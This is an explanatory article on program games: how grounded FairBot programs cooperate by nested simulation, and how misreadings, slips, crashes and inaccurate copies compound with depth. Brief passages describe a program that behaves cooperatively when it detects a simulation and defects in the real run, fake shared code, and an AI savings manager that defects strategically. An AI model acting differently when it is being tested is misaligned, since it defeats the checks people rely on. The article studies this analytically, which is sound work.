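# How errors compound when cooperating programs simulate each other

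## How two programs can cooperate by simulating each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read or run the other players' programs before choosing an action. Economists and computer scientists have written about such games since the 1980s, mostly because they allow cooperation where players who choose actions directly have no reason to cooperate. A program can simulate its opponent by running the opponent's program and then copying the action it takes. If the opponent's program works the same way, it runs the first program in turn, and the simulations nest, possibly dozens of levels deep. An error at any level can change the action the outermost program takes, and therefore the payoff. The scheme works as long as no simulation goes wrong, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest game in which to see why.

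### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple form of the dilemma. Two strangers must each choose between raising their own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's payoff by 3. Each cares only about their own payoff. Game theorists call taking the 1 "defecting" and giving the 3 "cooperating". More generally, a player who cooperates gives up an amount c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. Here c = 1 and b = 3. The table lists your payoff first and the other player's second.

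| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 1 by defecting. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

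In the game that Oesterheld (2022) defines in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, each player submits a program, which takes the other player's program as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The table above gives the payoffs. Programs may flip coins, and a program that never finishes counts as choosing a default action, say "defect". A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

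Several people independently found a cooperative program equilibrium, beginning with R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Their program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. But the program compares texts, so both programs defect if one copy has an extra space or states the same rule with its two clauses in the other order. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the program. The two versions defect on each other, although both programmers had exactly the same intention.

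It seems better, then, to look at what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. The obvious program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This would work if only one player used it, because the other player, knowing this, would do best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both players submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer.

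### The grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a small amount of chance. His program, published as εGroundedFairBot and here called the grounded FairBot, is three lines long:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:  return Cooperate
    otherwise:           return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

The grounding probability ε is the chance that the program cooperates without simulating anyone, which ends the chain of simulations. The last line runs the opponent's program against the grounded FairBot and returns the opponent's output.

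Suppose Ada and Ben both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and stops if the number is below 0.05. Ada's real run could go as follows.

1. Ada's program draws 0.41 and starts a simulation of Ben's program.
2. The simulated Ben program draws 0.77 and starts a simulation of Ada's program.
3. That simulated Ada program draws 0.12 and starts another simulation of Ben's program.
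4. This last Ben program draws 0.03 and returns "cooperate" without simulating anyone.

The answer now passes back up the chain. The simulated Ada program receives "cooperate" and returns it, the simulated Ben program above it does the same, and so does Ada's real program. The run that stopped the chain is three simulations below the real run, so the chain has depth 3. Ben's real program builds a separate chain with its own random draws, and that chain may stop at once or run to depth 40.

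A chain has depth k exactly when k runs in a row fail to stop and the next one stops. Each run stops with probability ε, independently of the others, so

P(depth = k) = ε(1 − ε)^k.

For ε = 0.05, the probability that the chain stops at depth 3 is therefore 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4.3%. The mean depth m follows from a short recursion. With probability ε the depth is 0; otherwise the program runs one simulation and starts a new chain, also with mean depth m. So m = (1 − ε)(1 + m), which gives m = (1 − ε)/ε, the figure Filan also gives in the interview. The distribution has a long tail, since the chance that a chain reaches depth n or more is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks slowly when ε is small.

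| Grounding probability ε | Mean depth | Median depth | Chance of depth 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 6 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 13 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 68 | 37% |

Ada and Ben can use different values of ε. Oesterheld's 2022 note requires only that at least one of the two grounding probabilities be above zero. If Ben sets his to 0, only Ada's runs can stop the chain. By the same kind of recursion, her real run then has a mean depth of 2(1 − ε)/ε, which is 38 simulations at ε = 0.05, compared with 19 when both use that value.

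*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that presents the program as a few lines of Python, criticises the long run times that repeated simulation can cause, and Filan raised the same complaint with Oesterheld, who largely agreed. Oesterheld suggested a compiler that recognises the opponent as another grounded FairBot, draws a depth from the distribution above, and works out how the innermost answer changes as it passes back up. For two grounded FairBots this is trivial, because the answer doesn't change. But the compiler has to recognise the opponent, and simulation is most useful when that is difficult. Cooper and colleagues recommend simulation for opponents such as large neural networks, which a program can run but may be unable to prove anything about.

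### Why both programs always cooperate

Two grounded FairBots cooperate with probability 1, even though each run has only a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating. The innermost run always returns "cooperate", because that is the only answer a run can give without simulating. The run above it copies that answer, and so does every further run up to the real one, however long the chain of simulations is. This would fail only if the chain never ended, which has probability zero.

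The same result comes out of two equations, which have the advantage that they also cover other opponents. Let p be the chance that Ada's program cooperates with Ben's, and q the chance that Ben's cooperates with Ada's. Ada's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise does what a fresh run of Ben's program does, so p = ε + (1 − ε)q. By symmetry q = ε + (1 − ε)p. Subtract both sides of each from 1:

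1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q) and 1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − p).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p). For any ε above zero, this holds only if p = 1, and likewise q = 1. With ε = 0, the equations reduce to p = q. Any shared value satisfies them, and the programs don't determine which, which corresponds to the infinite loop. The grounding action determines the outcome when ε is above zero. A version that defected with probability ε and otherwise copied would always defect against itself, for the same reason.

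The equation p = ε + (1 − ε)q holds whatever program Ben submits. If he submits DefectBot, which always defects, q is 0 and the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. If he submits CooperateBot, which always cooperates, q is 1 and the grounded FairBot always cooperates too. An opponent therefore raises its chance of receiving 3 by cooperating. According to Oesterheld's 2022 note, two grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium in this game for grounding probabilities up to 2/3.

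Since the grounded FairBot responds only to behaviour, it also cooperates with programs built very differently. For example, one program searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Against the grounded FairBot the proof is short, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. The proof-searching program therefore cooperates, and the grounded FairBot copies it. Oesterheld shows the same for other proof-based programs, with one exception. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. The grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded FairBot cooperates only one time in twenty.

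Filan was unhappy that the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, when it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Oesterheld was less sure that this is a defect. He argued that an opponent who knows the subject might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. He conceded that this argument hardly applies to a tournament in which many entrants write bad programs. He also thought the behavior would be hard to remove, because a program would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected, and it is unclear what that question means for a program that will in fact cooperate.

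### Where the program came from, and its likeness to tit for tat

A commenter on a web forum described the program in 2013, before Oesterheld's paper, in connection with tournaments between programs that can read their opponents' source code. Jessica Taylor later gave a more abstract version, NicerBot, in a comment that the paper cites. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It learns that probability from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device, so it runs no chain of simulations. The oracle supplies values of p and q that satisfy the two equations above, and for two NicerBots the only such values are p = q = 1.

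Oesterheld added a general link to repeated games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played over many rounds, a well-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The grounded FairBot does something very similar within a single round. The run that stops the chain corresponds to round one, where a player has seen nothing yet and cooperates. The run above it corresponds to round two and copies round one, and so on up to the real run. In the chain traced above, Ben's innermost run is round one, Ada's simulated run is round two, Ben's outer simulation is round three, and Ada's real run is round four. The computer starts with the last round and must work down to the first before any round has an outcome.

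The simulation matches the repeated game closely enough that payoffs in one can be worked out from the other. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round, compared with defecting throughout, and nothing afterwards. The grounded FairBot has the same loss against DefectBot when its real run happens to be "round one", which has probability ε, so its expected loss is ε × 1, or 0.05 in the example. Oesterheld proves that such properties transfer in general, and his construction also works with strategies other than copying. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, each level observes only the level directly below it, so the strategy can depend only on the opponent's last move. This rules out grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection. A program that ran several simulations at every level in order to see more would risk creating a tree of calls that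 grows faster than the grounding can stop it.

Unlike two people playing tit for tat, who share one history, Ada's program and Ben's program each generate their own. Ada's real run may be round four of one imagined game while Ben's is round forty-one of another. Unless the programs share a source of random numbers, Oesterheld told Filan, the back-and-forth inside each program is "complete fiction" as far as the other is concerned. This mismatch is harmless between two grounded FairBots that make no errors, because chains of every length return "cooperate". But if a chain can return "defect", Ada's may do so while Ben's does not, and then one player cooperates and gets nothing in return.

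## Stating what can go wrong in a single simulation

Ada's program simulates Ben's by running a copy of it, reading the answer, and returning that answer as its own. Two grounded FairBots are guaranteed to cooperate only if every step works at every level of the chain. The copy may differ from Ben's real program or crash. Ada's program may misread the answer or return the opposite of what it read.

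### Two error rates

Each of these failures has one of two effects on Ada's program. The false defection rate, α, is the chance that the program treats a simulation as "defect" when it should have returned "cooperate". The false cooperation rate, β, is the chance that the program treats a simulation as "cooperate" when it should have returned "defect". The published papers on program games don't use such rates, but the formulas below follow from the grounded FairBot's three lines by elementary probability.

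Suppose α = 0.04 and β = 0.01. If Ben's program always cooperates, Ada's program reads "cooperate" 96% of the time. If Ben's always defects, hers reads "cooperate" 1% of the time. If Ben's program cooperates with probability q, the two cases combine:

P(Ada's program reads "cooperate") = q(1 − α) + (1 − q)β = β + (1 − α − β)q.

The factor multiplying q is the reliability, κ = 1 − α − β, which is 0.95 here. It is the fraction of a change in Ben's chance of cooperating that shows up in what Ada's program reads after one simulation. When Ben switches from DefectBot to CooperateBot, his chance of cooperating rises by 100 percentage points, and the chance that Ada's program reads "cooperate" rises by 95. There are no errors when κ = 1, and the reading is unrelated to what Ben's program does when κ = 0, as when Ada's program replaces every answer with a coin flip (α = β = 0.5). If both error rates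 equal δ, then κ = 1 − 2δ.

How two programs fare depends on the kind of error as well as on reliability. If α is zero, two grounded FairBots always cooperate, however large β is, because the innermost run returns "cooperate" and no run above it ever receives a "defect" to misread. If β is zero and α is not, a chain that should return "cooperate" can return "defect", even when κ is the same in both cases.

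### How each failure maps onto the rates

In the table, μ is the chance of misreading an answer, σ is the chance that a run returns the opposite of what it decided, and χ is the chance that a simulation crashes or runs out of time.

| Failure | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread output, equally likely for both answers | μ | μ | 1 − 2μ |
| Slip | σ | σ | 1 − 2σ |
| Crash or timeout, after which the program defects | χ | 0 | 1 − χ |
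| Crash or timeout, after which the program cooperates | 0 | χ | 1 − χ |
| Inaccurate copy | chance that the copy defects where the original cooperates | chance that the copy cooperates where the original defects | 1 − α − β |

Misreading is unlikely if programs return one of two fixed values. But Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also model large language models, with prompts written by people as the programs. The answer may then be a piece of text. Suppose Ada's program searches this text for the word "cooperate" and treats anything without it as defection. Then "I'll give you the 3" produces a false defection, and "I won't cooperate" produces a false cooperation. A stricter reader that accepts only the single word "cooperate" would avoid nearly all false cooperation but produce more false defection. So μ can differ between the two directions, and a programmer can reduce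 one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

### Slips

A slip happens when a program decides on one action and returns the other, for example because of a fault in the last step before output. Unlike a misreading, a slip can happen in a run that simulates nothing and so has no answer to misread. In the chain traced earlier, Ben's innermost program drew 0.03 and returned "cooperate" without running Ada's. If it had slipped, it would have returned "defect", and every run above it would have copied that.

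That chain has depth 3. With three simulations and four runs, it has three chances to misread and four chances to slip. In general, a chain of depth k has k + 1 chances to slip. At depth 0, for example, Ada's real program stops at once and decides to cooperate without simulating anything, but it still defects with probability σ.

Slips and misreadings can occur in the same program. If a run would return "cooperate" with probability r when it never slips, then with slips it returns "cooperate" with probability

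r(1 − σ) + (1 − r)σ = σ + (1 − 2σ)r.

When a run simulates, r is β + κq, so a change in q changes the output by (1 − 2σ)κ times as much. This factor is the product of the two steps' reliabilities. With κ = 0.95 for reading and a 1% chance of slipping, it is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93.

### Crashes and the choice of fallback

Ada's program can usually detect a crash, unlike the other failures. It must then return something, so the fallback Ada chooses determines which kind of error the crash becomes.

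If the program defects after a crash, it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − χ)q. A crash then matters only when Ben's program would have cooperated, so it is a false defection with α = χ. If the program instead cooperates after a crash, its chance of cooperating is

ε + (1 − ε)[χ + (1 − χ)q] = ε′ + (1 − ε′)q, where ε′ = ε + (1 − ε)χ.

This is the formula for an error-free grounded FairBot with a higher grounding probability. The table equivalently lists this case as false cooperation with β = χ. With ε = 0.05 and a 2% chance of a crash, ε′ is 0.069. Two such programs still always cooperate, and the mean depth of their chains falls from 19 to about 13.5. If simulations of DefectBot crash as often as others, the program cooperates with DefectBot 6.9% of the time instead of 5%.

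The cooperative fallback therefore looks much better if crashes are accidents, but Ben could cause them on purpose. Suppose he submits a program that never finishes, and Ada's program cooperates whenever a simulation exceeds a time limit. Ben's real program counts as defecting, since that is the default action, so he gets 4 and Ada gets 0. If Ada's program defected after a timeout instead, Ben would get 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15 on average. Cooper and colleagues exclude this move by leaving the outcome undefined when programs fail to halt, and by considering only programs that halt with probability 1 as best responses. Without such a rule, Ada has to weigh accidental crashes by honest opponents against deliberate ones.

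*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) deliberately includes failed simulations in its model. A single device simulates the whole interaction, including the simulations inside it, and shows the results to both agents before they act. Each attempt to start a further simulation has some chance of failing, say 1%. If it fails, the agents at that level act without having seen anything, as a program does after a crash, and the chain of simulations ends. The chance of failure can also change with depth, for example if a human overseer must pull a lever for every new simulation and at some point loses patience. A fixed limit on the number of simulations is more damaging in this model, because agents who have seen the maximum number know that they are in the real interaction. The model then corresponds to a repeated game with a known last round, and in the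 Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium outcome is defection.

The effect of a time limit depends on depth in a similar way. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, the forum post discussed earlier, contains a program called BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent and copies the answer, but defects if it has no answer within one second. The post uses BudgetBot to show that willingness to cooperate is not enough. Another program in the post inspects BudgetBot's code, correctly concludes that BudgetBot would cooperate if its simulation returned "cooperate", and cooperates. But if BudgetBot's simulation of that program takes longer than a second, BudgetBot defects. The post adds that BudgetBot can time out against the grounded FairBot just as easily.

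Suppose each nested simulation takes 10 milliseconds, so 100 of them fit into the one-second limit. BudgetBot has no grounding probability, so only the grounded FairBot's runs, which are every other run, can stop the chain. With ε = 0.05, BudgetBot times out if the first 50 of these runs all fail to stop the chain, which has probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. These timeouts occur without any malfunction, because the outermost clock started first and runs out first when the chain is long.

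A timeout can also get a program disqualified. This was the rule in a tournament of short JavaScript programs that Filan took part in. Under such a rule, a fallback helps a program only if the program also sets its own, tighter time limit.

### Copies that differ from the original

Ada's program may simulate code that is not what Ben actually submitted. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that the other party might share fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. In the extreme case, Ben submits DefectBot and gives Ada the code of CooperateBot. The simulation then always returns "cooperate", so β = 1, α = 0 and κ = 0. It gives no information about Ben's program, and Ada's program always cooperates. An honest mistake, such as sharing an outdated version that differs on a few inputs, would give much smaller rates.

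Even an exact copy can act differently if it can tell that it is inside a simulation. A program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, which again produces false cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues think this is avoidable in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each submit a program that decides how much to donate to a charity, and a third party, Cecile, runs the nested simulations and pays out what the outermost programs return. The programs exchange no other information with the world, so, barring flaws in Cecile's implementation, they cannot tell the real run from a simulated one. But if the programs had to log into their owners' bank accounts to make the donations, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply the more a program interacts with the world.

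### An opponent that flips coins

A simulation can also disagree with the real run when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose Ben submits a program that cooperates with probability 0.7, whatever program it faces. Ada's program simulates it and gets "cooperate", but in the real run Ben's program draws again and defects. This happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and the reverse happens equally often, so the simulation disagrees with the real run 42% of the time even though α and β are both zero. Counting these disagreements as errors would make a faultless simulator look only slightly better than a fair coin flip, which would disagree 50% of the time.

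Defining α and β therefore requires saying exactly what a simulation "should" return. Cooper and colleagues treat programs as deterministic and give them random sequences as part of their input. The code, the opponent and the random sequence together determine one correct answer, and any other answer is an error. In their version without shared randomness, each program has its own private sequence, so a simulation of Ben's program gives a fresh draw from its behaviour, independent of the draw the real program makes.

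Slips fit this definition, because the code and the random sequence determine one action and the program returns the other. But they are a borderline case, because if Ben's real program slips 1% of the time, a simulation that also slips 1% of the time represents it quite accurately. It is still useful to count slips as errors, since neither player intended them.

Whether simulation helps can depend on how much the simulator learns about the opponent's randomness. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) compare two cases in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. In pure-strategy simulation, the simulator learns the exact action the opponent will take, including the results of any coin flips, while in mixed-strategy simulation it learns only the probability of each action. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, the simulator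 wins every game with pure-strategy simulation and gains nothing from mixed-strategy simulation.

They also describe a trust game in which Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's robot cooperates, each gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes the whole loan. Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. If she learns its exact action, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than without simulation. If she learns only the probabilities, Bob can submit a robot that cooperates with probability slightly above 100/120, or about 83%. Alice then expects a small gain from lending, so she lends, but the gain doesn't cover the cost of simulating. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium she refuses the loan.

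The grounded FairBot does neither. It sees one random sample of Ben's behaviour. The 2024 paper leaves this case to future work, listing "multiple, stochastic samples" among the forms of simulation still to study. The grounded FairBot copies the sample, so its chance of cooperating falls in step with Ben's. If Ben cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, he gains 0.05 on average by defecting, but the chance that Ada's program cooperates falls by 0.95 × 0.05, which lowers his average payoff by about 0.14. So he can't exploit it by defecting occasionally, as he could with Alice. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how severely a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. The grounded FairBot happens to punish such an opponent roughly in proportion to how often it defects.

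However, the sample does not distinguish deliberate defection from error. Ada's program reads "cooperate" 95% of the time if Ben's program defects on purpose 5% of the time and there are no errors, and also if Ben's program always cooperates and α is 0.05. Ada's program responds the same way in both cases, although Ben has done nothing to deserve it in the second.

### What the published models assume

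Most models of simulation in games leave out errors. In the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its exact action. In their main example, which resembles the trust game above, Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate an AI system that would manage her savings. In the cooperative equilibrium she does so five times out of six, and the system still defects 7% of the time. All of that defection is strategic, since a simulation never misleads her. The paper assumes that simulation is "perfectly reliable" and states that it will ultimately be necessary to go beyond this assumption. The 2024 paper on randomisation calls perfect prediction of an opponent's action often unrealistic, but it changes only what the simulator learns, so that Alice learns the exact probabilities of the opponent's actions instead of the action itself.

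The 2024 paper also mentions some models with noise. In games with espionage, a player can pay for a signal that is only probabilistically related to the opponent's action. In oracle games, the chance of learning the opponent's action depends on how much the player pays. Game theory with "translucent players", where each player has some chance of seeing the other's change of plan, amounts to free but unreliable simulation. These models cover imperfect observation of another player's choice, but not a simulated opponent that itself acts on an unreliable simulation, as happens when two grounded FairBots simulate each other.

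The simplest way to extend α and β to such a chain is to assume that errors at different levels are independent and that the rates are the same at every level. An error in one simulation then doesn't change the probability that another simulation in the chain goes wrong, or that the chain stops at a given level. These assumptions are plausible for occasional misreadings and slips, but wrong for BudgetBot's timeouts, which happen only in long chains, and for an inaccurate copy, which has the same flaw wherever Ben's program appears in Ada's chain. When the assumptions hold, each run that simulates reads "cooperate" with probability β + κq, where q is the chance that the run directly below it returns "cooperate", whatever happened further down.

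## Computing the probability of cooperation at each depth

We can calculate the chance that the real run cooperates by applying the rule β + κq once for each simulation in the chain, from the innermost run outwards. The published papers on program games don't include this calculation, but biologists and economists have studied the same process in repeated games between players who make mistakes, and their results provide an independent check.

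### One chain, from the inside out

Take a chain of depth k and number its runs from the inside out, so that run 0 stops the chain and run k is the real one. Let r(k) be the chance that run k returns "cooperate". Run 0 always does, so r(0) = 1, and each further run follows the rule

r(k) = β + κ · r(k − 1).

This is a Markov process, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. It has two states. A "cooperate" turns into "defect" with probability α on its way up one level, and a "defect" turns into "cooperate" with probability β. One value, s, stays the same from level to level. It satisfies s = β + κs, which gives s = β/(α + β). Subtracting s from both sides of the rule leaves

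r(k) − s = κ · [r(k − 1) − s].

So every simulation shrinks the distance to s by the factor κ. The distance starts at 1 − s = α/(α + β), and therefore

r(k) = β/(α + β) + κ^k · α/(α + β).

If both error rates equal δ, this becomes 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)^k/2. If false defections are the only errors, it becomes (1 − α)^k.

Ada's chain in the earlier example had depth 3, so with δ = 0.01 the formula gives 1/2 + 0.98³/2, or 97.06%. Counting the cases gives the same number. Her real program cooperates if none of the three simulations goes wrong, which has probability 0.99³ = 0.970299. It also cooperates if exactly two go wrong, because the second error undoes the first, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297. With symmetric errors, a program cooperates whenever the number of errors in its chain is even. If the only possible errors are false defections, a single error at any level makes every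 run above it defect, because no later error can undo it.

| Depth | α = β = 0.01 | α = 0.01, β = 0 | α = 0.04, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.679 |
| 20 | 0.834 | 0.818 | 0.487 |
| 50 | 0.682 | 0.605 | 0.262 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.366 | 0.205 |
| 200 | 0.509 | 0.134 | 0.200 |

For the first ten levels or so, it hardly matters whether false cooperation occurs as well as false defection. With a 1% false defection rate, cooperation falls by roughly one percentage point per simulation either way, because there are few defections yet for a second error to reverse. In long chains, cooperation falls towards zero if only false defections occur, but levels off above zero if both errors do. When the false defection rate α and the false cooperation rate β are both 0.01, it levels off at 50%, and the excess over 50% halves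 about every 34 simulations. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.01, it settles at 20%, because a "cooperate" is four times as likely as a "defect" to change at each level.

κ is 0.98 both when α is 0.02 with no false cooperation and when the error is symmetric at 0.01, but at depth 50 the real run cooperates 36% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

The probability of cooperation, r(k), levels off at β/(α + β) whatever run 0 returns. It falls to that value when run 0 returns "cooperate" and would rise to it if run 0 returned "defect". Two grounded FairBots cooperate only because run 0 returns "cooperate", and the influence of that first answer fades as the chain of unreliable simulations gets longer.

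Run 0 can slip too, so when slips are the only errors, the probability of cooperation at depth k becomes 1/2 + (1 − 2σ)^(k+1)/2. At σ = 0.01, this lowers the probability at depth 10 from 0.909 to 0.900.

### Averaging over depths

Weighting each r(k) by the probability of depth k, ε(1 − ε)^k, and adding up gives the chance p that a grounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself:

p = β/(α + β) + α/(α + β) · ε/(1 − (1 − ε)κ).

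A one-line recursion gives the same result without any sum. The real run cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise it reads the answer of a run whose chance of cooperating is also p, so

p = ε + (1 − ε)(β + κp).

Rewriting this in terms of defection gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)[α + κ(1 − p)]. Solving for 1 − p then gives the defection rate:

1 − p = α(1 − ε)/(1 − (1 − ε)κ).

The product (1 − ε)κ in the denominator is the program's responsiveness, λ, which is how much the program's chance of cooperating rises when its opponent's chance rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, λ is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

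The formula separates a program's own errors from their compounding through simulation. Against CooperateBot, which simulates nobody, the grounded FairBot runs at most one simulation and defects with probability α(1 − ε), here 0.95%. Against a copy of itself, it defects 1/(1 − λ) = 1/0.069 ≈ 14.5 times as often, or 13.8% of the time. A 1% error rate therefore has little effect in a test against a simple opponent, but it makes two copies of the grounded FairBot each defect about one time in seven.

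| ε | Mean depth | p with α = β = 0.01 | p with α = 0.01, β = 0 | α × mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.668 | 0.503 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.524 | 0.091 | 9.99 |

Each program draws its own random numbers, so errors in Ada's and Ben's real runs are independent. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, both cooperate 74% of the time, exactly one cooperates 24% of the time, and both defect 2% of the time. In the standard example, each player receives 1 + 2p on average, which is 2.72 here, compared with 3 if both always cooperated.

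If the two programs shared their random numbers, as in one of the settings that Cooper and colleagues study, both chains would have the same depth. Long, unreliable chains would then occur together, and mutual cooperation would be slightly more frequent, at 75.5%. Neither player's average payoff would change, because in this game it depends only on how often each program cooperates, not on whether they cooperate together.

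The probability of cooperation has to be averaged over all chains, because putting the mean depth into the formula for a single chain gives too low a figure. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the mean depth is 99. The real run cooperates 57% of the time at that depth, but 67% of the time on average over all chains. Short chains raise the average, because nearly one in ten chains has a depth below 10, and those cooperate more than 90% of the time. Most defections come from long chains. At ε = 0.05 and the same δ, the 36% of chains with 20 or more simulations produce two thirds of all defections.

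### A bound from the mean number of simulations

The defection rate, 1 − p, is at most α times the mean number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε. This follows because κ is at most 1, so the denominator 1 − (1 − ε)κ is at least ε. At ε = 0.05, the bound is 19α.

The bound can also be derived without algebra. The innermost run returns "cooperate", so the real run can defect only if a false defection occurred somewhere in the chain. The probability of at least one false defection is no greater than the expected number of them, which is at most α times the expected number of simulations. This argument requires only that each simulation that takes place has at most an α chance of producing a false defection. Errors at different levels need not be independent, so the bound holds even when the exact formulas fail.

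How tight is it? Writing m for the mean number of simulations, the exact defection rate is

1 − p = αm/(1 + (α + β)m).

The bound is therefore too high by a factor of 1 + (α + β)m. At ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, that factor is 1.18, so the bound of 9% is close to the true 7.6%. At ε = 0.01, the factor is almost 3. At ε = 0.001, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

For a fixed ε, the defection rate stays within a fixed multiple of the error rate, however deep some of the chains go. Engineers call this graceful degradation. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan listed something similar among the properties one might want from such programs, which is that a program that fails should "fail not so badly". Neither knew of a good formal version. For the grounded FairBot, one candidate is the bound that the defection rate is at most (1 − ε)/ε times the error rate. This multiple is 9 at ε = 0.10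 and 999 at ε = 0.001, so the guarantee weakens quickly as ε shrinks.

### Which probability is smaller

Oesterheld describes ε as "some small probability". Error rates are usually small too, and the result depends on which of the two is smaller.

There is another way to describe an unreliable simulation that makes this easier to see. With α = β = 0.01, a simulation behaves exactly as if it returned the true answer 98% of the time and replaced it with a fair coin flip the other 2%. Half of those flips are right by luck, which leaves a 1% chance of error. Now follow the chain from Ada's real run downwards. Each run does one of three things:

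- With probability ε it stops and cooperates.
- With probability (1 − ε) × 0.02 it replaces the answer with a coin flip, and nothing further down matters.
- Otherwise it passes on whatever the next run returns.

So the outcome depends on whether a stop or a coin flip comes first. At ε = 0.05, a stop comes first with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.019), or 72.5%, and then the real run cooperates. In the other 27.5% of cases it cooperates half the time, for a total of 86.2%, as before. If the error rates are unequal, the coin flip has probability α + β and lands on "cooperate" with probability β/(α + β).

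If errors become rarer while ε stays fixed, a stop nearly always comes before a coin flip, and p tends to 1. If ε becomes smaller while the error rates stay fixed, a coin flip nearly always comes first, and p tends to β/(α + β). This limit is one half when errors are symmetric. It is zero when the only errors are false defections, so for very small ε two programs would almost always defect even if both their authors wanted cooperation.

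If ε and δ shrink together, the probability of cooperation depends on their ratio. The programs cooperate 66.8% of the time when ε = δ = 0.01 and 66.7% of the time when ε = δ = 0.001. Making every simulation ten times as reliable doesn't increase cooperation if the programmer also makes ε ten times smaller, because a stop still comes first in only about one chain out of three.

The same comparison settles the case ε = 0, where the error-free equations allowed p and q to share any value. Adding a little grounding leaves full cooperation as the only solution, while adding a little symmetric error instead leaves only one half. Knowing that both quantities are "negligible" is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. "Small" in Oesterheld's description can mean small compared with the payoffs at stake, but ε must also be large compared with the error rates. How large it should be depends on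 how much payoff a higher ε loses against uncooperative opponents.

### The same effect in noisy tit for tat

Researchers studying repeated games found the second of these limits long before anyone wrote a grounded FairBot. Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) showed that the performance of tit for tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak's *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?* (2007) lists the inability to correct mistakes as one of tit for tat's two weaknesses.

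To see why, suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ada and Ben, move at the same time in every round, and each sometimes does the opposite of what they intend. Ada's move in round 10 copies Ben's in round 9, which copied Ada's in round 8, and so on back to the start. Ben's move in round 10 belongs to a sequence that shares no moves with hers. Each sequence is the chain from the previous sections run forwards in time, with a slip possible at every step. After one mistake, the players take turns defecting, since each punishes the other's last punishment, until a second mistake changes the pattern. In the long run, each player cooperates half the time, independently of the other, so all four outcomes are equally common. With the standard example's payoffs, the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 per round.

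That figure doesn't depend on the error rate, because a lower rate only delays the decline, and in an endless game the delay has no effect on the average. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that, for all strategies with finite memory, if errors occur with a small probability e, play escapes from any repeating loop after a time of order 1/e and then settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it began. For this reason, the paper leaves first moves out of its definition of a strategy. The first move produces cooperation for the grounded FairBot, and it can matter only because the chain stops after a finite number of steps.

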